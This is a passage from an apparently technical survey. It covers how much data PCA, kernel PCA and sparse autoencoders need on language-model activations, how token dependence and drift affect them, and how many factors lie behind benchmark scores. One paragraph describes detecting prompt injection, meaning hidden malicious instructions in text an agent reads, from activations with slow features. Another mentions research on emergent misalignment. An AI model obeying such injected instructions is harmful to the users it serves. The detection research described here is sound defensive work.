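Bai and Ng also limit extreme values, the dependence between rows and the dependence between factors and errors. Under these conditions, the error in the factor values of any given row shrinks in proportion to 1/√p or 1/√n, whichever is larger. As with PCA generally, this error is measured after a suitable rotation of the factors.

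For activations with 4,096 dimensions, √p is 64, so the guaranteed rate stops improving after 4,096 tokens. More tokens make the directions more accurate, but we still estimate each token's factor values from its own 4,096 noisy measurements. In the example where every loading is 0.1, an analyst who knew all the loadings exactly would still misjudge a token's factor value by about 0.16 standard deviations.

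Kutateladze adapts the theorem to kernel PCA by applying the same conditions to the transformed variables. The adaptation covers only kernels that produce finitely many transformed variables, such as polynomial kernels, so it excludes the Gaussian (RBF) kernel.

Even for polynomial kernels, the stated rate looks too optimistic. It replaces p with the number of transformed variables, which is 5,050 squares and products for 100 benchmarks. But those 5,050 variables contain only 100 independent errors. Each benchmark's noise affects every product that involves it, so the errors are correlated in large groups and the second condition probably fails. The accuracy of the factor values then likely depends on the number of original variables, which is 100.

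### A guarantee for bounded kernels

For the Gaussian kernel, Kutateladze combines two older results. Let Σ be the true covariance of the transformed data and Σ̂ its estimate from n independent observations. The size of the difference, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, is the most by which it can stretch a vector of length one. If k(x, x) never exceeds κ, the covariance bound is that

‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≥ (1 + √(ε/2)) × 2κ/√n

has a probability of at most e^−ε. The Gaussian kernel has κ = 1, because every observation has a similarity of 1 with itself. At 95% confidence, ε is about 3.0, so the difference is less than 4.45/√n.

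The eigengap lemma turns this into a statement about components. For the i-th component, let δ be the smallest difference between any two of the leading i + 1 eigenvalues. If ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ < δ/4, the error in the component is at most

4‖Σ̂ − Σ‖/δ,

where the error is the sine of the angle between the estimated and the true component.

With an eigengap of 0.05, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The lemma applies once 4.45/√n is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125.
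2. This requires √n to be at least 356, or about 127,000 independent observations.
3. An error of at most 0.1 requires a difference ten times smaller, so n has to be a hundred times larger, about 12.7 million.

At 127,000 observations the guarantee is still empty, because it limits the error to 1, and no sine can exceed 1.

An eigengap of 0.05 is also a generous assumption. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel add up to at most 1, so the smallest gap can be 0.05 only for the first five components. For the first ten, the smallest gap is at most 1/55, and the lemma needs at least 960,000 observations to apply.

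The two rings from the kernel PCA example show how much these numbers overstate the data needed. With γ = 1, the component that separates the rings has a variance of 0.05702, and the next two have 0.05497 each. The gap is 0.00205, so the lemma applies only after about 75 million points and guarantees an error of 0.1 only after 7.5 billion. The formula for mixing between neighbours gives about 150,000 points for a typical error of 0.1, which is about 50,000 times fewer than the guarantee requires. The small gap is still a problem, since with 1,500 points the three components would be thoroughly mixed.

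The covariance bound is so loose partly because it uses only the fact that the similarities are bounded, so it has to hold for the worst such data set. The eigengap lemma then assumes that the whole sampling error turns the component towards the one with the closest eigenvalue. In practice the error is spread over many directions, and most of it has little effect on the component.

Kutateladze acknowledges that his proof relies on crude inequalities. One step uses an upper limit of 4 for a quantity that can't exceed 1, and correcting that alone would reduce the required number of observations from 127,000 to about 76,000. The lemma is still useful for showing that this number grows with the inverse square of the eigengap, but it isn't a sensible way to choose a sample size.

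### Kernels in thousands of dimensions

A large p creates a different problem for kernel PCA. In *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, El Karoui (2010) studied kernels that are smooth functions of x'y/p or ‖x − y‖²/p, with n and p large and of similar size. He proved that, under conditions on the data, the kernel matrix becomes almost the same as a linear one. Kernel PCA then essentially performs linear PCA.

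This happens because distances in a high-dimensional space are nearly all the same. Take two activations with 4,096 independent normal entries of variance 1. Their squared distance averages 8,192 and has a standard deviation of only 181, or 2.2%. The kernel function is therefore only ever evaluated over a very short interval, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough interval. For inner-product kernels, El Karoui's approximation has three parts:

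- a constant, which centring removes;
- a multiple of XX', which gives the factors of linear PCA;
- a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises all eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

The Gaussian kernel has an extra part, which after centring contains one nonlinear quantity, the squared length of each observation. Length also mattered most when Fang and colleagues used kernel PCA to detect unfamiliar images, though in that case removing it improved detection.

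How close the kernel is to linear depends on how many directions the data really vary in. The next table assumes that the variance is equal in each of those directions and that γ is set so that γ‖x − y‖² averages 1. The ranges cover one standard deviation either way.

| Directions with variance | Standard deviation of squared distances, relative to their mean | Range of similarities |
|---|---|---|
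| 2 | 100% | 0.14 to 1.00 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 0.36 to 0.38 |

A larger γ doesn't solve the problem in the last row. For γ‖x − y‖² to vary by about 1 between pairs, γ has to be so large that γ‖x − y‖² averages 45. Similarities are then around e^−45, which is practically zero, as usually happens when γ is very large. Inner-product kernels are more flexible. *Inner-product Kernels are Asymptotically Equivalent to Binary Discrete Kernels* (Liao and Couillet, 2019) divides x'y by √p instead of p, which keeps the inner products from concentrating around zero.

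Exact kernel PCA on activations usually falls within El Karoui's range of sample sizes. The similarity matrix for 20,000 tokens already takes up 3.2 gigabytes, and 20,000 is only about five times the 4,096 activation dimensions. He also warns that the Nyström method can approximate nonlinear components unreliably in high dimensions. So even if linear and kernel PCA give similar factors, the activations may have curved structure that the kernel could not detect.

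However, activations may not meet El Karoui's conditions. He assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent variables and that no direction has a very large variance. The weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B and the estimate that activations vary in at most about 22 independent ways both suggest that activations are closer to the middle row of the table. A different theory applies when the data lie on a fixed manifold and the number of observations grows. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) recounts an earlier proof that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix then converge to those of a fixed operator on the manifold. According to El Karoui, kernel PCA is genuinely nonlinear in the low-dimensional version of this setting.

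Kutateladze's economic forecasts are a useful test case because they use 127 series and windows of just under 120 months, which fits El Karoui's assumption that n and p are similar. The sigmoid and Gaussian kernels still forecast better than linear PCA at long horizons. A plausible explanation is that economic series move together so strongly that they vary in far fewer than 127 directions.

Before applying his theory, El Karoui suggests plotting two histograms, one of ‖x‖²/p over observations and one of x'y/p over pairs. If the first isn't tightly concentrated around one value, or the second isn't concentrated around zero, results of this kind are unlikely to help. For activations, it makes sense to subtract the mean before plotting, since a large mean makes all the inner products positive.

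### Sparse autoencoders

There is much less theory about how many tokens an SAE needs. One difficulty is deciding what counts as success. The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovering a particular underlying structure as a separate goal. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on recovering the same features from a fraction of the data holds only in the limit, so it can't be used to calculate how many tokens are needed.

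*Dictionary Learning* (2025) counts the pieces of feedback on chosen activations that a learner needs to work out which directions matter, rather than the observations needed for a reliable summary. In one sparse version of the problem with p dimensions, the learner needs at most on the order of p(p + 1)/2 − 1 pieces of feedback, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions. This is the number of free entries in a symmetric p × p matrix once its overall scale is ignored. The matrix is L'L, where L is the dictionary, and it stays the same when L is rotated, so even complete feedback of this kind leaves the individual features undetermined.

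The 2026 paper *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes that activations are sparse combinations of many true features. It proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for all of them approximately recovers the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary adds progressively rarer ones. If this is right, the number of tokens needed depends mainly on the rarest feature an analyst cares about, and extra tokens won't reveal a feature that the dictionary has no room for.

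As a simplified example, suppose a feature appears on one token in 100,000 and adds a vector of length 10 to the activation, and the rest of the activation acts as noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The feature adds only about 0.001 to the variance along its direction, so linear PCA would need more than 4 billion tokens to detect it.

Now suppose we know which tokens contain the feature. Averaging the activations from 40 of them gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the true one, which requires about 4 million tokens in total. A similarity of 0.95 requires about 380 occurrences, or 38 million tokens. An SAE has to learn both where the feature occurs and its direction, so it should need more data than this. But unlike PCA, it can make use of the feature being absent from most tokens.

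In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, reconstruction converged long before the individual features did, which also suggests that the number of observations needed depends on the summary's purpose. The researchers describe single-feature probing accuracy as broadly constant between 5 million and 500 million activations, but for one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B it rose from 0.756 to 0.805. This increase is larger than the 0.035 difference that Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison on this test, although he measured that threshold on another SAE.

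The choice of activations also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, farthest-point sampling selected activations that were 29% longer than average. The resulting SAEs reconstructed ordinary activations less well but had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons across models, SAE types and sample sizes.

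Choosing texts by topic could be a more direct way to find a known but rare concept. If the feature in the example appears on one token in 1,000 in a specialised collection, collecting 40 occurrences takes 40,000 tokens instead of 4 million. However, the dictionary then describes that collection, and its other features may be poor summaries of ordinary text.

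## What if the data are dependent or change over time?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that observations are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. People often confuse this with stationarity, which requires means, variances and covariances not to change over time. Data can meet either condition without the other. A hundred rolls of a fair die followed by a hundred rolls of a loaded one are independent but not stationary. If each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the series can be stationary even though neighbouring values are strongly correlated.

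Kutateladze's guarantee for bounded kernels assumes independence as well as stationarity. His monthly economic data are serially dependent, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. He acknowledges this, but takes his good forecasts as a sign that something like the guarantee still holds. The forecasts are fairly weak evidence, because factors can improve a forecast without being close to the true components. His theorem for polynomial kernels allows some dependence between months.

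The usual tests for whether a series needs differencing to make it stationary have little power in small samples, so he followed a convention for each type of series instead. Differencing removes trends, but the variances and covariances may still change over fifty years.

### What dependence costs

Suppose a series is Gaussian and values k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^k. To estimate its variance, we average the squared deviations from the mean, and two such squares k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^(2k). These correlations multiply the sampling variance of the average by

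1 + 2(ρ² + ρ⁴ + ρ⁶ + …) = (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

The effective sample size is therefore n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, a million tokens are equivalent to about 105,000 independent ones. The formula for estimating a mean has ρ in place of ρ², which gives only about 53,000.

PCA depends on variances and covariances, so the token counts in the previous section are best read as effective counts. Shuffling the tokens doesn't recover the lost information, because PCA gives the same result whatever the order of the rows.

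Correlations in real activations seem to fade more slowly than ρ^k. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For tokens on which a feature was active, they measured how strongly the model's activation still pointed in that feature's direction τ tokens later. Their score is 1 if the whole increase above the average remains and 0 if the activation has returned to its average.

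In ordinary documents, the score fell roughly in proportion to τ^−0.32. Luo and colleagues also made a control text by joining intact sentences from different documents, which removes the continuity between sentences, and there the exponent was about −0.9. Under these curves, the score at a distance of 64 tokens is 26% of the score at one token in ordinary documents, but only about 2% in the control. Most of the long-range dependence therefore comes from the document as a whole rather than from the structure of individual sentences.

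For Gaussian data this score would equal the correlation between the two positions. As a rough illustration, suppose the correlation is 0.5τ^−0.32. Then, for estimating a variance, 100 consecutive tokens give as much information as 19 independent ones, and 1,000 give as much as 82. Ten times as many tokens from the same document therefore give only about four times as much information, while ten unrelated documents give ten times as much as one.

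An analyst who needs independent observations, for example to apply the kernel guarantee, can take one token from each document. With 1,000 unrelated documents of 1,000 tokens each, this leaves 1,000 observations, although the full collection is equivalent to about 82,000 independent ones. The theory then applies, but the estimate is worse than one that uses all the tokens.

### What drift does

Drift is a more serious problem than dependence because it can change what the summary describes. Suppose the observations are independent. Along one direction, they have a variance of 1 within each half of the data, but their mean shifts from +3 in the first half to −3 in the second. Along a perpendicular direction, they have a variance of 4 and a mean of 0 throughout.

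Over the whole data set, the variance along the first direction is 1 + 3² = 10, or 10/14 = 71% of the total. This makes it the leading component, but nine-tenths of its variance comes from the shift between the halves. Within either half, the same direction explains only 1/5 = 20% of the variance, and the other direction is the leading component. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the 71% estimate more precise, but it would still be misleading.

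Drift can also hide a factor. If two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.8 in the first half and −0.8 in the second, one component explains 90% of the variance in each half. In the pooled data the correlation is zero, and each component explains 50%.

If the analyst knows when the change happened, subtracting each half's own mean fixes the first example. It doesn't help with the second, because the means never changed. Only fitting each half separately would reveal the factor there.

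### Are activations stationary within a text?

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) treated a token's position in its text as time. They compared activations from two language models with artificial series built to be stationary. At each position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways in which the activations vary) across texts. It rose steadily with position in the real activations but stayed nearly constant in the artificial series. The correlation between tokens a given distance apart also depended on their position in the text, which weak stationarity rules out.

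Lubana and colleagues also found that the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. Some of this is probably chance, because in a space of 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B's, 500 random directions account for about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector. The result is evidence that activations depend on earlier ones. They present it as evidence against stationarity, but a stationary series with strong correlations could give the same figure.

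They then prove that standard SAEs assume independent tokens. The SAE's training objective adds up one term, ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), for each token. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes given the activations, if the codes have the prior probability

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

The prior is a product of identical terms, one for each token, so it treats the codes as independent and identically distributed. Under this prior, the number of active features has the same distribution at every position, even though later activations may need more features.

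This result is weaker than it may sound, because a prior is only a starting assumption. The data can override it, so SAE codes for neighbouring tokens can still be highly correlated. ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can also use more features late in a text if the activations require it, since only TopK fixes the number of active features per token. The independence argument also applies to linear PCA, because its squared error is a sum over rows too.

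A second proof shows that if activations lie on a curved surface with at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an SAE with low error must use different features for some points that are very close together. The earlier estimate was that activations in small models vary in up to about 22 independent ways, so an SAE with 20 active features could meet this condition, but one with 64 probably wouldn't.

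Luo and colleagues tested how much an ordinary SAE loses by ignoring earlier tokens. They added a correction to its reconstruction that let each feature contribute again, along its own direction, in proportion to its activity τ tokens earlier. For Pythia, on new documents, correcting with the previous token's features removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's remaining error. That SAE already explained 93% of the variance, so the gain was about 0.06% of the total variance. For Gemma, the correction removed about 0.4% of the remaining error using the previous token and 0.02% using the token 16 places back. Features from unrelated text gave no improvement.

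The effect is real but tiny. A more flexible correction that combined different features might reveal a larger effect, but these numbers give little reason to expect that ordinary SAEs reconstruct badly because they ignore token order. The stronger reason to use earlier tokens is that doing so might produce features more useful to an analyst.

### Autoencoders that use earlier tokens

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE then encodes the remainder. The independence prior applies only to the novel part, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong even there.

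After training on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little of this pattern. The predictable codes also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb.

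The content of the predictable part is less clear. It makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. This is probably because the predictable part mostly supplies the mean activation, which is the same for every token and therefore perfectly predictable. The predictable part's smoothness also comes partly from the method, since an average over earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the tokens are.

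Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the standard encoder, which sees one token at a time, and change the training objective. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Let zᵢ and zᵢ' be the high-level codes of the two tokens in pair i, and let s be cosine similarity. The loss includes the term

−log[exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ')) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ'))],

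where j runs over all pairs in the batch, and a matching term with the two tokens' roles swapped. It is small when a token's high-level code resembles its neighbour's more than it resembles codes from other pairs. Without the comparison with other pairs, training could make the codes similar by making them the same everywhere.

On Gemma-2-2B, these Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance, against 76% for BatchTopK. The high-level features identified the subject of exam questions better than ordinary SAE features. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the comparison with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours, the score fell by 0.07 for identifying the subject and by 0.10 for identifying the particular question.

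Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated passages, including a letter by Charles Darwin and a mathematics question. The most active features mostly changed where one passage ended and the next began, though some stayed active in later passages. The researchers suggest the model itself may retain earlier context.

In Persistent SAEs, Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each feature should last. Feature j has an ordinary sparse value aⱼ(t) at token t, and a state

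hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t).

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. If λⱼ is close to 0, the state follows the current token, and if it is close to 1, the state averages over many tokens. Training produced small values of λⱼ for most features and large ones for a few.

Luo and colleagues also retrained Temporal SAEs. The next table compares their smoothness scores with those in the original paper. The score is the largest jump in a feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged over features and texts. Lower scores mean smoother features.

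| | Pythia, high-level | Pythia, low-level | Gemma, high-level | Gemma, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The results agree for Gemma but are reversed for Pythia, where the retrained high-level features were rougher. Both teams used the same layer, number of active features and dictionary split, so the method may be less reliable than the original results suggest.

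Comparing reconstruction is harder, because states fade gradually and many of them are above zero at once. The decoder of a Persistent SAE reads about 560 non-zero entries per token on Gemma, while an ordinary SAE's reads about 20. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured explained variance when each decoder could read only its largest entries:

| Method, on Gemma-2-2B | 20 largest | 40 largest | All |
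|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 71.7% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Temporal SAE | 68.1% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Persistent SAE | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 29.4% | 31.9% | 62.3% |

The ordinary BatchTopK SAE was best in every column, though its lead over the Persistent SAE was small. Temporal Feature Analysis did much worse here than in its developers' tests, where it matched BatchTopK. Those tests used a different layer and twice as many tokens, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

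The slowest 1% of features in the Persistent SAE followed the subject of a text well. In a sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the average similarity of their states was 0.57 higher within a sentence than between sentences. The difference was 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features. It was only 0.03 for the sparse values used to compute the Persistent SAE's slow states, so nearly all of the effect comes from averaging over tokens. Luo and colleagues report that adding a moving average to an already trained SAE worked less well than learning the features and their timescales together.

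They also tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads text containing hidden malicious instructions. They ran Gemma-2-2B on records of another model's actions and trained a classifier to recognise an injection from Gemma's activations at the end of the suspicious text. They then applied it to activations up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs worked best at the start but fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

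The later signal probably comes from slow features becoming active again because the model still carries the information, a possibility that Luo and colleagues also mention. The highest λ among the slow features they list as examples for Gemma is 0.918, so such a feature loses half of its state in about eight tokens and would have practically none left after 350. The states themselves could explain the later signal only if other features last far longer. A monitor could also record the alarm when the injected text appears.

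### New texts and new model versions

Many SAEs are trained on third-party web text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that some of this text may be out-of-distribution for the language model, so the SAE learns features that describe the text collection rather than the model. They instead train the SAE on text that the model generates from an empty prompt.

They tested this by training pairs of SAEs with different seeds and counting the features that appeared in both. On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features did so when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. The share was 23% with text generated by the smaller Pythia-1.4B. But for SAEs trained on Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text gave 71%, the same as two of the three instruction collections.

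The method did not produce more stable features than ordinary web text did. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, 9.1% of features recurred with generated text, 9.4% with the web collection FineWeb and 10.7% with the Pile, which mixes web pages, books, papers and code. Generated text had the higher percentage in only one of ten such comparisons, by half a percentage point. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is already varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

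Generated text did reduce the number of fake features in five of seven models. Cho and colleagues use this term for SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. However, the generated texts may be less representative than the method requires. For Gemma-2B, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token, and the frequencies of first tokens differed considerably from the model's own probabilities.

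A similar question arises when the model itself changes, because training new SAEs after every round of fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and researchers often reuse the old ones. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tests this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained one set of SAEs on the base model and another on the instruction-tuned version, then inserted each set into the instruction-tuned model. The two sets affected the model's behaviour in nearly the same way at five of the six layers, but not at the deepest layer.

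This is encouraging, but similar average behaviour doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. Fine-tuning could leave a direction unchanged but change how later layers use it. The result also comes from only one model and one kind of fine-tuning.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) involves a larger change. The researchers trained a 2.1-million-feature SAE on the base GPT-4o model's activations on documents, then applied it to chats with later versions, so both the text and the model changed. To separate the two effects, an analyst can run both versions on both kinds of text and compare the SAE's reconstruction error in all four cases. If the error is also high when the base model processes chats, fine-tuning isn't the main cause.

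*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) looks for SAE features whose activity changes when Gemma 3 1B is fine-tuned separately on four tasks. The SAE stayed the same, so the researchers reason that any difference must come from the model.

That is partly correct, but the SAE can still misdescribe the change. If fine-tuning adds a new direction that isn't in the dictionary, part of it will appear as changes in old features that point in roughly the same direction, and the SAE won't reconstruct the rest. A small shift in the mean activation can also push many features across their thresholds at once. Measuring the change in the activations directly, and checking how much of it the SAE reconstructs, would show how far to trust the feature-level description.

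### Rolling windows, refitting and tracking the error

A rolling window, like the one in Kutateladze's forecasting test, uses only recent observations. Its length involves a trade-off. Suppose a variable's mean moves by d per observation, and its variance around that mean is σ². The average of the last w observations lags behind the current mean by about dw/2, and its sampling variance is σ²/w if the observations are independent. The expected squared error,

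d²w²/4 + σ²/w,

is smallest when w = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3).

With σ = 1 and d = 0.001, the best window has 126 observations and a typical error of 0.11. If values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k, the sampling variance is about 19 times as large, so the best window grows to 336 observations and its typical error rises to 0.29. Dependent data need a longer window, but drift requires a shorter one, so data with both may have no good window length. The problem is worse for PCA, which usually needs far more than a few hundred observations in thousands of dimensions.

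Refitting on new data keeps a summary up to date but can make it hard to compare with earlier results. Principal components may change sign or order, so an alarm set on the third component may end up monitoring something else. With SAEs, many features change with the seed even on the same data. Before attributing a change in features to drift, an analyst should refit on the old data with a new seed to see how much changes without drift. Starting the new fit from the old weights preserves more features, but some may remain only because the fit started there.

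Refitting takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to wait until the old summary stops working. The usual warning sign is a rise in reconstruction error, but the error can stay the same even when the drift is large. In the example where the mean moves from +3 to −3, suppose an analyst fits PCA to the first half and keeps only the direction with variance 4. The average squared error is 1 in the first half and 1 + 6² = 37 in the second, so the change is obvious. If the analyst had kept the drifting direction instead, the error would be 4 in both halves. Tracking each factor's mean and variance along with the error would reveal the drift.

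The error can also rise when nothing is wrong. If later tokens are harder to reconstruct, as the rising intrinsic dimension suggests, a batch of longer documents will look like drift. Comparing tokens at similar positions avoids this.

Dependence also makes false alarms more common. Suppose a monitor averages the error over 1,000 consecutive tokens and uses the formula for independent data to set a false alarm rate of 5%. If the errors of neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, the actual rate is about 26%. If the correlation is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the rate is about 65%. Averaging the error within each document and then comparing documents gives a much more realistic threshold.

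## How many factors lie behind benchmark scores?

Researchers analysing tables of benchmark scores have variously reported one, two, three and eight factors. They disagree partly because their tables differ and partly because they used different rules to decide how many factors to keep. PCA doesn't settle the number, because it returns as many components as there are benchmarks, provided there are enough models.

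### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 85%. In the earlier example of five benchmarks with correlations of 0.6, the first component explains 68% and the other four explain 8% each. The first three reach only 84%, so the analyst has to keep four, three of which are arbitrary contrasts.

Henry Kaiser's rule of 1960 keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed 1. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 has less variance than a single standardised benchmark. For the five benchmarks, the rule keeps only the average score. But in small samples, noise alone pushes many eigenvalues above 1. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues exceed 1, and the largest is a little over 3.

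Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, takes this noise into account.

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them by size.
2. Fill many tables of the same shape with independent random numbers and compute their eigenvalues too.
3. For each rank, find the average random eigenvalue, or the value that 95% of the random tables stay below.
4. Starting with the largest, keep components until a real eigenvalue falls below the random one of the same rank.

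Parallel analysis can miss a real factor when another factor is very strong. Suppose there are five coding benchmarks and five reading benchmarks, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.6 between the groups. The eigenvalues are 7.2 for the overall average, 1.2 for the contrast between coding and reading, and 0.2 for each of the other eight components. In random tables with 156 models and ten benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is about 1.3, so parallel analysis keeps only the average, while Kaiser's rule keeps both. The contrast falls below the random value because the random tables spread ten units of variance over ten components, whereas the real table has only 2.8 units left after the first component. With 1,000 models, the random value falls to about 1.1, and parallel analysis keeps the contrast too.

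Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, applied both rules to their own Danish benchmark and to four other leaderboard tables:

| Leaderboard | Models | Tests | Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danoliterate | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
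| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

In two cases, parallel analysis kept more factors than Kaiser's rule. The original form of parallel analysis should hardly ever do this, because the second random eigenvalue is nearly always above 1, the cutoff in Kaiser's rule. Holm and colleagues presumably used a version for factor analysis, which first removes each test's own variance and therefore compares the data with much lower random values. Two teams that report parallel analysis may thus have used quite different thresholds.

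Holm and colleagues say that one factor explains 95% of the variance in Danish scores, but their own PCA gives 75%. The shares of the two leading factors add up to 100% in their results for three of the five tables, so the 95% is probably a share of only the variance that the factors account for, excluding variance specific to each test. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check that the ranking of models was reliable, but this doesn't show whether the number of factors would change with other models.

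### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances goodness of fit against the number of factors. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text). Together these explained 82% of the variance.

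The fit was weak. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should normally be at least 0.95, was 0.70. RMSEA, a common measure of misfit that should be no more than about 0.08, was 0.26.

A few models also have a very large influence on the factors. Two versions of InstructGPT davinci have reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, while the next highest score is 1.04. These two versions account for 78% of the reasoning factor's variance, based on the sum of squared scores. The smallest InstructGPT model has a language-modelling score of −4.00 and accounts for 56% of that factor's variance.

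The obvious test would be to refit without these models. Burnell and colleagues instead checked robustness by running a Bayesian factor analysis, which copes better with small samples, on the same table. It gave almost the same three factors, but didn't assign a law-school admission test to any of them. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the estimation method, but it could still depend on those three models.

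In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in their table of 77 models. This is less impressive than it sounds because the table has only a handful of benchmarks. Even with eight unrelated benchmarks, three components would explain at least 37.5%. We also can't tell from a high total whether the second and third components are more than noise.

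*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities under a general one, but a statistical model with that structure gave negative variances, which are impossible.

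Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly and a two-factor model did little better. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some also depend on a narrower one, in this case covering knowledge and reading. The model also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, and they added one of those pairs only after seeing where the model fitted badly. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

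The researchers' main check was whether near-identical models affected the results. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates in several ways, leaving samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591. The results were very similar in all three. This is useful evidence, but the 591-model sample excluded models mainly by comparing their names and sizes, so two models with different names could still come from the same original. The median size was 7.24 billion parameters, almost exactly that of the popular model Mistral 7B, which suggests that many of the models were derived from it.

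The choice of tests probably matters more. Nine of the 12 tests come from MMLU, and the three composites for specialised knowledge correlate at 0.98 to 0.99 with each other, so they practically measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow selection may inflate the general factor.

### Eight skills, one factor, or a general factor plus "Claudiness"

*From Benchmarks to Skills* reports eight factors from its 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The researchers used Kaiser's rule and an 85% variance threshold, and had two language models help name the factors. Parallel analysis might have kept fewer, because in random data of this shape the eighth eigenvalue is about 1.9, nearly twice Kaiser's threshold of 1.

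Some of the eight factors are better supported than others. Nine benchmarks have loadings of 0.78 or more on the general language understanding factor, while the highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38.

This study includes the most thorough removal tests. The researchers refitted the factors five times without a random 30% of the models, and the new factors were within 14 degrees of the old ones. Leaving out one benchmark at a time moved them by at most 2.4 degrees. When they fitted six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or disappeared, with angles of 43 to 60 degrees.

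These tests are stronger evidence for the subspace than for the eight named skills. Before measuring the angles, the researchers rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible, so the eight factors could look stable even if a fresh analysis would have chosen different axes and names. Dropping one benchmark out of 44 is also a mild test. PCA changed little under the same removals, but in that case the researchers took the stability as a sign that PCA was insensitive to the structure they were looking for.

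They also tried to predict missing scores by estimating the eight factor values for 20 models from 12 benchmarks, then using those values to reconstruct all 44 scores. The mean squared error was 0.095, while guessing the average would give an error of about 1 if the scores were standardised. Repeating the test with one factor would show how much the other seven improve the predictions.

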